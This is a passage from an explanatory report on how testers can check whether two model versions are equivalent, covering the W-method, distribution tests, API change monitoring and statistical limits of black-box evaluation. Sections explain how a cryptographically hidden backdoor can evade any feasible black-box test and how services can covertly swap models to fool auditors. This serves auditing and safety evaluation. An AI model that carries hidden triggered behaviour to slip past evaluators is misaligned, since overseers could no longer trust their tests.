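If the machine in the box passes all of these tests and has at most k extra states, it agrees with the expected machine on every input of any length. Roughly, this is because passing the tests shows that the box contains a separate counterpart for each expected state, which leaves at most k other states, each within k inputs of a counterpart. Trying every sequence of k inputs from the counterparts therefore reaches every state. Adding one more input tests every move out of those states, and the sequences from step 2 check which state each move leads to.

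In the four-state example, if the tester knows that the machine in the box has at most four states, correct answers on 14 short strings prove that it gives the right answer on all strings, however long. Without the W-method, the tester would have to try all 127 strings of up to six letters. But each extra state the machine might have roughly doubles the number of tests, because the strings use a two-letter alphabet.

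| Extra states allowed | Strings to test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 59 |
| 10 | 15,359 |
| 20 | about 15.7 million |

In general, the number of tests for an expected machine with *n* states and *p* possible inputs grows in proportion to *n*² × *p*ᵉ⁺¹, where *e* is the number of extra states (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*). Each extra state therefore multiplies the number of tests by *p*. Later methods use fewer tests in practice, but none improves on the W-method in the worst case.

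The combination lock shows why. A lock that never opens needs only one state, while a lock with a six-digit code needs six to track how many correct digits it has received, from zero to five. With one expected state, ten inputs and five extra states, the formula gives 10⁶ tests, the same as the number of possible codes. Each extra digit in the code adds one state to the lock and multiplies the number of codes by ten.

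Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three designs, assuming each time that the correct version had no extra states. A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which found eight errors. One part of a process control system, with 5 states and 4 inputs, needed 48 tests, which found a subtle error that common methods of the time, such as running every branch of the program at least once, could have missed. The third design, for telephone switching, needed 135 tests, and Chow had carefully checked only a few of them. Allowing for one extra state in the correct version of the graphics language would have raised its number of tests from about 400 to roughly 7,000.

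The weak point is the assumed number of extra states. Chow called it a matter of human judgment. Vaandrager and Melse think that a small number is unrealistic for a closed box, because each additional yes/no variable in a program can double its states. They instead assume that every state in the box lies within k inputs of a state that the tester already knows how to reach. Suppose the expected machine has one state and ten inputs, and k is 2. Under the traditional assumption, the thousand possible three-input tests cover machines with up to three states. Under the new one, the same tests cover machines with up to 111 states (1 + 10 + 100), provided that none of the states is more than two inputs from the start. They proved that two standard families of tests, one of which includes the W-method, already have this wider guarantee, while three other well-known methods do not always have it.

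This is a big improvement for programs with many extra states close to familiar ones. It doesn't help with locks, whose last state lies five correct digits away from the start. Language models would also need a very large number of tests, about 10¹⁴ to try every three-token continuation of a single prompt.

### What no general method can do

Chow noted that the general problem of choosing tests that are sure to reveal every error "is not solvable". The best-known result of this kind is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. Being equivalent to a given program A is one such property.

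To prove this case, suppose there were a perfect checker for equivalence to A, where A is a program that gives an answer on at least some inputs. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, does whatever A does. The new program is equivalent to A exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. So no such checker can exist, even one that can read the code.

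De Nicola and Hennessy faced the same limit. The notation they used can simulate any computer, so no computer can list all the true equivalences in it. They found rules that prove every true equivalence between programs, but applying one of them requires checking infinitely many statements.

Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether two programs are equivalent, but people can still prove that particular programs are. It also applies only to programs with no limit on memory or running time. A plain language model reads a limited amount of text and does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so the theorem doesn't rule out a complete comparison of two such models. An agent that can write files and run its own code without limit is in effect a general-purpose computer, so the theorem applies to it.

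Cryptographers define equivalence by how much computing power the observer has. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing, even if an observer with unlimited time easily could. For example, a well-encrypted message looks like random digits to anyone without the key. For language models, this notion comes closest to the claim that nobody could find a difference with realistic effort. But cryptographers can prove it only for systems they build around a mathematical problem they believe to be hard, and two ordinary versions of a model have no such structure. The notion is also a reason for caution, because it shows that two systems can differ in ways that no feasible amount of outside testing would reveal.

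### What carries over to language models

If a model has a fixed context length and always gives the same reply to the same prompt, a tester could in principle determine whether two versions are equivalent by trying every possible prompt on both, because the number of prompts is finite. But there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of exactly ten tokens. At a billion prompts per second, testing those alone would take more than 200 billion billion times the age of the universe, and current models accept prompts of many thousands of tokens. In practice, replies to the same prompt also vary somewhat, as the repeated runs described earlier showed.

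The W-method needs far fewer tests than trying every input, but still too many to run on a language model. The reference model has at least 10⁴⁷ states if it can repeat a ten-token passage, and the number of tests grows with the square of that. Nobody has a small bound on how many extra states the new version might have, and each one would multiply the work by 50,000. The method also assumes that replies aren't random. Kocsis and colleagues have extended it to machines that can take several paths on the same input and to machines that add up numerical weights. Their general framework can also describe machines that change state at random, but a tester can only estimate a probability from repeated samples, so any result would have a margin of error.

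Chow's proof also requires that nothing outside the machine's own states affects what it does next. Chow allowed a few yes/no variables by counting each combination of state and variable values as a separate state. The original telephone design had 23 states and seven such variables, so it could have needed up to 2,944 states. An agent that keeps notes in a file could need far more, since a one-kilobyte file can have 2⁸¹⁹² different contents. A new tool can add more outside memory even after testing ends.

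Fine-tuning a model produces a different machine, so a proof about the original no longer applies. De Nicola and Hennessy's definition can cover fine-tuning if the tests include training the model on some data and then asking it questions. Under such tests, the bilingual model from the Korean experiment no longer matches its English-only counterpart. So a developer who claims that two models are equivalent has to say whether this holds for people who can only send text, people who can also attach tools, or people who can change the weights. The tests should include everything those people can do.

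Equivalence is much easier to prove when a system limits the inputs it can receive. Larrauri and Bloem study a component whose inputs all come from another component that the tester already understands, so the tests need to cover only the inputs that can arrive. Their method handled combined systems of up to a thousand states. If a company uses a model only to answer 200 fixed questions that customers pick from a menu, with sampling switched off, it can run all 200 on both versions. If every answer matches, the versions are equivalent for that service, apart from small variations between runs. The company can also use the W-method on the ordinary software around a model, such as the logic that decides when an agent needs a person's approval. That logic may have only a few dozen states.

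## What can a test of whole output distributions detect?

The W-method doesn't work on language models, partly because their replies are random. The two-sample test introduced earlier allows for this randomness by checking whether a single distribution could plausibly have produced both models' replies to the same prompts.

The auditor first has to choose a prompt distribution, which sets how likely each prompt is to occur in the test, and the result holds only for that choice. The test also has to measure how similar replies are, because two samples of a few hundred replies may not have a single one in common. Llama 3, for example, picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens.

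### How Model Equality Testing works

*Model Equality Testing* gives two replies one point for every position at which they have the same token. (This is a string kernel, a rule for scoring the similarity of two texts, based on the Hamming distance.) The test then works as follows:

1. Draw the same number of replies from model A and model B on the same prompts.
2. For each prompt, find the average similarity between two of A's replies, between two of B's replies, and between one of A's and one of B's.
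3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions that is zero if they are the same.
4. Mix all the replies together, deal them at random into two groups, and repeat the calculation many times.
5. Flag a difference if fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one.

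Suppose A answers a question with "the sky is blue" and "the sky is grey", while B answers "a sky of blue" and "a sky of grey". If each word is a token, A's two replies match in three positions, and so do B's. A reply from A matches one from B in 1.5 positions on average, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. Four replies can be split into pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits give distances of 0 and −3. The real split gives the largest distance, but this would happen one time in three even if A and B had the same output distribution, so the auditor needs more replies.

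The researchers measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. They used 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages as prompts and drew an average of ten replies per prompt from each model. The altered models either stored their weights less precisely or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test's median power was 77.4%.

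Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test always detected the change when Llama-3.1 8B's weights were cut from 32 bits to 4, but it detected the 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. For Gemma-2 9B, it detected even the 4-bit version only 12% of the time. The test was better at detecting fine-tuning. After one pass through 1,000 training examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages.

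The researchers also compared completely different models. The test nearly always told them apart, except within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B 76% of the time, using 250 replies from each. These two models' average MMLU scores were within 0.1 points of each other, so comparing whole replies can reveal a difference that an average score misses.

Even with unlimited samples, this version of the test can miss differences between models because it compares each position separately. Suppose A recommends either "drug X, 10 mg" or "drug Y, 50 mg", each half the time, and both doses are correct. B picks the drug and the dose independently, so half of its replies contain the wrong dose. Each drug and each dose appears equally often in both models' replies, so the distance is zero. Other kernels can detect any difference given enough samples, but they need many more.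 One of them counts only exact matches between whole replies, which are rare in a small sample.

### An audit of commercial services

In the summer of 2024 the researchers used the test on 31 endpoints (addresses where customers send requests to a model) run by nine companies. Each served one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of its model, because companies commonly use either. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

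Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. One of the researchers co-founded that company, though the team did not share the work with any of the audited companies before publishing it.

On a set of programming tasks, endpoints whose output distributions were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39). In some pairs, both models scored below 10% but had very different outputs, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense. The distance between outputs shows that two models differ, but it is little help in judging whether the difference matters.

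### Ranking replies against a trusted copy

A company that wants to cheat could answer most requests with the advertised model and a few with a cheaper one. It could also spot an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once, using ordinary user requests:

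1. Get one reply to each of 100 prompts from the service.
2. Get 100 replies to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own computer.
3. Score every reply by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens tend to fall.
4. Find where the service's reply ranks among the 100 trusted ones.

If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its replies land too often near one end or in the middle, the models differ. The test needs the model's weights, so it doesn't work for models that only their developer can run.

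Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a different model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. For a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. For hidden instructions to ignore safety training, the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 and the MMD test 0.75 to 0.82. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

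*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, raises a problem for both tests. Honest services may also change a model's output by using a different temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is), discouraging repeated words, or adding their own instructions. The researchers raised each test's threshold until 16 to 19 such set-ups would pass. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a service that sent 10% of its traffic to another model.

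Their own method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that still look very unlikely for the advertised model. At each of 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms on at most 6.9% of audits. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. Power ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the length of the replies and which service supplied the old version. A company comparing two of its own versions has an easier task, since all the replies in one sample come from the new version. Still, the result suggests that successive versions can be hard to tell apart once a test allows for ordinary variation.

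Another way to reduce this variation is to compare behavior that an honest service is unlikely to change. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test of which tool a model picks when several would do the same job. A service's extra instructions may change a model's wording without changing its choice of tool. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one-token answers, such as the "random" numbers a particular model tends to favor.

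### Watching a service for changes

Users, and regulators who have assessed a model, also want to know whether a service changes later, which requires repeated testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a very cheap way to do this. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities that the service reports for its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average ten requests from each period and use random splits to check whether the averages have changed.

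This works because fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities on unrelated prompts. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The method is worse at detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. One step of LoRA moved a small test model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

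Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Without confirmation, outsiders cannot tell whether a suspected change was a new model or new hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned probabilities.

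*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a test that no longer needs the model's probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied to be the first token of the output. Suppose the two tokens have exactly equal scores, and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model now picks that token 50.25% of the time, a change that would be hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it picks it 99.995% of the time. If one token had been far ahead from the start, the model would have picked it every time at that temperature, both before and after the update.

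To find such prompts, the researchers send many short ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keep any that get more than one answer. They later send five of these prompts again, three times each. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two answers to a prompt has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer all three times, so checking only one prompt would raise many false alarms. All five would do this by chance in only about one check in a thousand.

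This method cost about a thirtieth as much as the best text-only alternative. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

### Allowing a tolerance

Any update would set off these sensitive tests, so a company that updates its model needs a test that ignores small changes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents one. A program scores each reply from 0 to 1 on one behavior, such as toxicity. The test compares the distributions of these scores and flags only differences larger than a chosen tolerance.

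The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and uses a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, to bet on how the two models' next scores will differ. If the models are the same, no strategy can be expected to make money, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore stop and declare a difference as soon as the total reaches $20, without fixing the number of prompts in advance.

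The tolerance lowers the return on every bet. Suppose the network's bets would grow the money by a steady 2% per prompt. With no tolerance, the total passes $20 after 152 prompts. A tolerance of 0.01 removes about 1% of the money per prompt, so passing $20 takes 306 prompts. A tolerance of 0.02 removes slightly more than the bets gain, so the total never passes $20.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on each of five groups of ordinary tasks and checked whether it had become more toxic. They set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The test detected all five changes. The most toxic version, fine-tuned on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. In a second experiment, they set the tolerance to how much Llama 3's translations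 changed when they added worked examples to the prompt. The test almost always distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger translation model within 100 prompts.

*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes setting the tolerance to the range of replies that harmless rewordings of the same question would produce. A model's replies count as unchanged if they stay within that range.

If the betting test finds no difference between two models, a company can't use that result as proof of equivalence, for the same reason that "no significant difference" between two scores doesn't prove them equal. The test may have missed a difference only because the auditor stopped it too early.

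| Test | What the auditor needs | Replies per check | What it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Text from both models | 250 from each | Most 4-bit compression, fine-tuning, most model swaps |
| Rank-based | Text, plus the reference model's weights | 100, plus 10,000 from the trusted copy | Some 4-bit compression, hidden instructions, fine-tuning |
| API-TAIL | Text, plus the reference model's weights | 200 | Another model answering 10% of requests |
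| Token probabilities | Reported probabilities | 10 of one token from each | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | Text at the lowest temperature | 15 of one token, after a search for suitable prompts | One step of fine-tuning |
| Betting | Text, plus a program that scores one behavior | Hundreds from each | Changes in that behavior beyond the tolerance |

### Why "close enough" costs more than "identical"

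Suppose there are *n* possible outputs, and the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all of them. In *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) proved that telling identical distributions from ones at least ε apart takes, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to the larger of *n*^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and *n*^(1/2)/ε². The first term dominates when ε is fixed and *n* is large. Estimating both distributions in full would take about *n*/ε² samples, which is far more when *n* is large.

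A tolerant test checks whether two distributions are fairly close or far apart, for example less than ε/2 apart or more than ε apart. This takes about *n*/log *n* samples. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) works out how many samples are needed for tolerances between zero and this level. A tiny tolerance requires no extra samples, but beyond that the number climbs steadily. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the number of samples grows.

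| Possible outputs | Identical or far apart? | Close or far apart? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 48 million |

A tester who asks whether two distributions are identical knows how much the counts should differ by chance, and can treat any larger difference as evidence that the distributions differ. If the tester allows some real difference, they have to measure its total size, and much of it may lie in outputs so rare that each appears in the samples once or not at all.

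With 10²⁵⁵ possible replies, even the question that needs fewer samples would take about 10¹⁷⁰ of them. The practical tests need only a few hundred because these formulas describe the worst case. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes hard cases in which two distributions are identical on all the common outcomes and differ only on the rare ones. Compressing or fine-tuning a model is usually easy to detect because it shifts common words too. A rare new ability that changes nothing else would be hard to detect.

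An auditor can also reduce *n*, the number of possible outputs. If a program marks each reply as pass or fail, there are only two, and testing with a tolerance becomes practical, but the test misses every change that does not affect the mark.

### A harmless change that the test flags

The chance that a test detects a difference between two models depends on how many replies the auditor compares. Suppose a company starts storing a model's weights in 16 bits instead of 32. The model's answers stay just as good, but the share of replies that begin with "Sure" rises from 50% to 53%. If the auditor compares 250 replies from each version, the test has about a 10% chance of flagging this change. With 10,000 replies from each, the chance is about 99%.

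The MMD test in *Model Equality Testing* rarely caught the change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, but the other tests the researchers tried could catch it every time with enough samples. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test always flagged one company's version of Mistral 7B because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it only 21% of the time. Moving Llama-3.2 3B to a different type of graphics card led the same test to flag it 14% of the time.

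### A new ability that the test misses

In the earlier example, the two versions differ only in Welsh, where only the new one is fluent. If one request in 10,000 is in Welsh, a random set of 25 prompts has a 0.25% chance of including a Welsh one. Drawing more replies to the same 25 prompts doesn't raise that chance.

A tolerance makes the Welsh change even harder to detect. Averaged over all prompts, the harmless change in opening words alters 3% of the replies, while the Welsh change alters at most 0.01%. Any tolerance wide enough to allow the harmless change therefore also allows the Welsh one. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to catch very isolated changes, such as a backdoor (hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off).

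Teaching a model Welsh would probably also change its English slightly, and a strict test might well detect that. But the same test would detect almost any update, including a harmless one. Companies comparing two versions of a model already know that the weights differ, so they learn very little from a test that detects a difference. These tests are more useful for catching a service that has changed its model while claiming otherwise.

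Abilities that appear only with tools or after fine-tuning are even easier to miss. A test that stops each reply after 50 tokens can't show whether a model with a scaffold could finish a long cyberattack. The bilingual model that later relearned Korean so quickly would probably also have passed a test on ordinary text.

The auditor can fix each of these problems once they know what to look for. They can send only Welsh prompts, run both models in the same scaffold, or fine-tune both on the same examples and compare the replies. With 25 Welsh prompts and ten replies to each, the MMD test would almost certainly tell the two versions apart. But Welsh prompts reveal only differences in Welsh, and the auditor would need another set of prompts for each other ability they suspect differs.

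## How much testing would rule out an untested difference?

Testers can put an upper bound on how often two models differ without knowing where the differences lie. Suppose a company runs the reference model and the new version on *n* prompts drawn at random from real use and counts the surprises, meaning cases where the new version does something important that the reference model would not do. If the true surprise rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* reaches 3. A tester who sees no surprises can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

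OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them sent one prompt a week, a test that found no surprises could still miss many among those 1.2 billion prompts.

| Tests without a surprise | Upper limit on the surprise rate | Surprises per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,600 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

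To lower the limit to one surprise a week, the company would have to run three times as many tests as it gets prompts in a week. That could be affordable, since at a tenth of a cent per prompt, 3.6 billion prompts would cost $3.6 million for each model. Judging the replies is harder, because only another program could compare that many. If that program misses half of the surprises, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it always misses one kind of surprise, more tests won't reveal that kind.

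### Very reliable software

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Aviation authorities expect the most critical systems on an airliner to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years. In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone can't establish such high reliability.

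Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. Similarly, if a tester starts out treating every surprise rate as equally likely and sees no surprises in 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing none in the next 10,000 is about 50%. The chance of seeing none in the next 1.2 billion is about 1 in 120,000. A tester with good reasons to trust the model beforehand can be more optimistic, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and not from the tests.

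### When test prompts differ from real ones

The rule of three assumes that each kind of prompt comes up as often in the test as in real use. Suppose the new version gives bad medical advice in Welsh, and one real prompt in 100 is a medical question in Welsh but only one test prompt in 10,000 is. A test with 10,000 prompts then has a 37% chance of including no such questions. If that happens, the tester will conclude that the surprise rate is below 0.03% when it is 1%.

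Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how bad this mismatch can get. The paper imagines two models. One is always safe, and the other behaves exactly like it unless a hidden condition holds. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Three numbers describe the problem:

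- ε is the largest share of test prompts that meet the condition.
- δ is the smallest share of real prompts that meet it.
- L is how much worse the unsafe model does when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tester sends *m* random test prompts, reads the replies and estimates the model's average risk in real use. The chance that no test prompt meets the condition is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the two models give the same replies, so the tester makes the same estimate for both. But their true risks differ by at least δL, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the average error for one of the two models is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

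Suppose one test prompt in 100,000 meets the condition, half of real prompts do, and the unsafe model always fails on prompts that meet it (ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5, L = 1). With 10,000 test prompts, the chance that none meets the condition, (1 − ε)ᵐ, is about 0.905, so the average error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The real average error is about twice this bound. When no test prompt meets the condition, the best guess is close to halfway between the two possible risks of 0 and 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.25 either way.

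If a random prompt satisfies the condition with probability ε, a tester needs 1/ε random prompts on average to find one that does, and about ln(1/η)/ε to find one with probability 1 − η. In this example, that is 100,000 prompts on average, or about 300,000 for a 95% chance. At 95%, the second formula gives about 3/ε, which is the rule of three solved for the number of tests.

Srivastava's models are a worst case, and according to the paper, its bounds don't imply that typical trained models hide a condition like this. Most updates change a model's replies slightly on all kinds of prompts, so an attentive tester would usually notice a change, though not necessarily identify it. The example also depends on a condition 50,000 times more common in real use than in the test. If the company draws its test prompts from real use, δ equals ε, and the bound drops from 0.11 to about 0.000002.

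A tester can also choose each prompt after reading the earlier replies, which is how people usually look for problems. Srivastava scatters the hidden condition at random over all possible inputs, so every prompt has the same chance ε of meeting it, however the tester chooses it. In the example, the chance that any of 10,000 prompts meets the condition is at most 10%. But the scattering also makes the condition as rare in real use as in the test, so the guaranteed error is (εL/4)(1 − *m*ε), which is again about 0.000002.

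Srivastava has to add a secret to get a large error against a tester who chooses prompts freely. The model checks whether two parts of the prompt match. Someone with the secret can make a matching prompt every time, but a tester without it can't find one in any feasible amount of computing time. This is like the earlier six-digit lock, but with cryptography protecting the code. A tester who can read the model's internals may be able to get around it. The result matters if somebody might have deliberately hidden a backdoor. Accidental differences tend to cluster by topic or language, which helps a tester who follows up on odd replies, for example by sending more Welsh prompts after one strange answer in Welsh.

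### When the model has seen the test

Testers also need prompts that the model has not trained on. Many companies report scores on public benchmarks, which are often in the training data. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what a tester can learn if the developer may have trained on every item in the test. The tester draws a sample of real inputs with their correct answers, sees the model's answers, and has to estimate the model's average score in real use. Talwar assumes nothing about the model, so it could have memorized the whole sample.

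Testing can rule out an untested difference only if real use is concentrated on a small number of inputs. Talwar calls such a distribution amenable. For any number *t*, let *a*ₜ be the share of use that falls outside the *t* most common inputs. A distribution is amenable if *a*ₜ approaches zero as *t* grows. Technically, every distribution over written prompts meets this definition, because one could list all the prompts from most to least common. In practice, what matters is how quickly *a*ₜ shrinks.

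For single words, the untested share of use shrinks quickly as the test list grows. Talwar cites a collection of Reddit posts of 4.2 billion words, 3.46 million of them distinct. The 1,000 most common words make up nearly three quarters of the text, the top 10,000 nearly 93%, and the top 100,000 nearly 99%. Testing a moderate list of words could therefore cover most of the use of a program that reads text aloud.

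Two programs could both pronounce every word in the tester's sample correctly, while one gets all the remaining words right and the other gets them all wrong. The tester would see identical results, but the true scores would differ by the leftover share, which is the share of use outside the sample. Talwar proves that the tester's error must therefore be at least half that share in some cases. With a sample of 10,000 words and 7% left over, that is 3.5 points.

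Talwar cites a study which found that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 "tasks". This suggests some concentration, but not much. Up to 70% of prompts lie outside those tasks, and a task is much broader than an input. Two people who want help with an email will send different prompts, and a model could handle one of them well and the other badly. Prompts are more concentrated in narrow services. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot, which will often get the question "How much is a monthly pass?" The agency should test exactly that question, even if the model saw it a thousand times in training, because customers will ask it.

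If two versions of a model may both have trained on a public benchmark, a tie on it is solid evidence only about the share of real use made up of those exact questions, which is close to zero for most benchmarks. Talwar acknowledges that the negative result depends on a very adversarial developer, and real models usually learn something general from their training data as well as memorizing parts of it. The company can also avoid the problem by testing on fresh prompts. The number of tests it needs for a given accuracy then doesn't depend on how spread out real use is.

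Fresh prompts with known correct answers can be hard to get, so Talwar also studies testers who can get more prompts but not more correct answers. The extra prompts help when the correct answers follow a known rule, which open-ended conversation doesn't have. Suppose a program is supposed to multiply by 7 and report the last two digits, and the tester suspects that it has memorized a few answers. To check its answer for 23, the tester picks a random number, say 58, and asks about 58 and 81 (23 + 58). The program should return 06 and 67, and the difference, 61, is the right answer for 23 (7 × 23 = 161).

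Comparing two models is easier than grading one, though, because the reference model's answers replace an answer key, so the tester can run both versions on as many new prompts as they like. They still need a way to judge which differences matter. Talwar's theory also assumes that real use stays the same, but a new version with new abilities may change what people ask for.

### Estimating what testing has not yet found

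The rule of three applies when the tests find no problems. Usually they find some, the developer fixes them, and the question becomes how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of problem. Ecologists ask a similar question about species, and often answer it with the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a biologist catches 100 butterflies and five species appear only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 5%. This is because a butterfly picked at random from the 100 has exactly a 5% chance of belonging to a species missing from the other 99.

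*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to software testing. A fuzzer feeds many randomly altered inputs to another program and watches for crashes. Böhme ran one on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and counted each distinct path that an input took through the code as a species. After 24 hours the fuzzer had tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 95 / 124.8 million, or about 1 in 1.3 million, down from about 1 in 140,000 twelve hours earlier.

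The fuzzer had found no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate in the same way. Böhme contrasts this with an older argument by Hamlet and Taylor that, however long a fuzzer runs without finding a flaw, nobody can say with any confidence that no flaw exists. Both can be right, because the estimate only concerns how often this fuzzer will run into a flaw, and an attacker who knows where to look could find one without it.

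The estimate also has a margin of error, which can be much larger than the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, for any distribution, the estimate is within 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*N*) of the truth with probability 1 − γ after *N* samples. For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is about 5 percentage points. For Böhme's 124.8 million inputs it is about 0.045 points, roughly 600 times the estimate. Such general guarantees are very loose when the chance is small, so the main evidence for the tiny figure is how well such estimates have worked in practice. They worked fairly well in Böhme's experiments, with some exceptions. Ten minutes into one run, a related method predicted that the tests would reach 71.7% of the code after 15 minutes. They reached 83.3%, because the fuzzer learns from its earlier inputs and had found a way into a new part of the program.

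Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to AI agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure the developer has not seen before. Like the test for behavior changes described earlier, it uses imaginary bets, so the developer can check the limit after every session and stop testing once it is low enough.

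The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A model acting as judge looked for concrete failures and sorted them into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The rule of three gives the same limit after 30 sessions, but only if none of them contains a failure. At most about a fifth of the sessions here contained any failure, so the chance of a new kind was at most about 20% to begin with, and it took thousands of sessions to show that it had fallen to half of that. So many were needed because hundreds of kinds of failure, though individually rare, add up to a sizable chance of meeting one of them.

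Checking that many sessions by hand takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which an automatic judge labels most sessions and a slower, more reliable judge checks a random sample. This cut the number of reliable labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method can also correct for a known mismatch between test tasks and real ones. If a kind of task comes up ten times less often in the test than in real use, each new failure on it counts ten times as much. This doesn't work if the tester doesn't know the real frequencies, or if the test leaves out a kind of task. As one source of realistic tasks, the researchers mention past conversations with users, which a developer can replay on a new model before release.

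The chance of an unseen failure can only go down as testing continues, provided that the system stays the same. An update changes the system, so a developer that ran 3,045 sessions on the old version can't apply the 10% limit to the new one without assuming that the two fail in the same ways, which is what it wants to show.

### Estimating what a model has not yet shown

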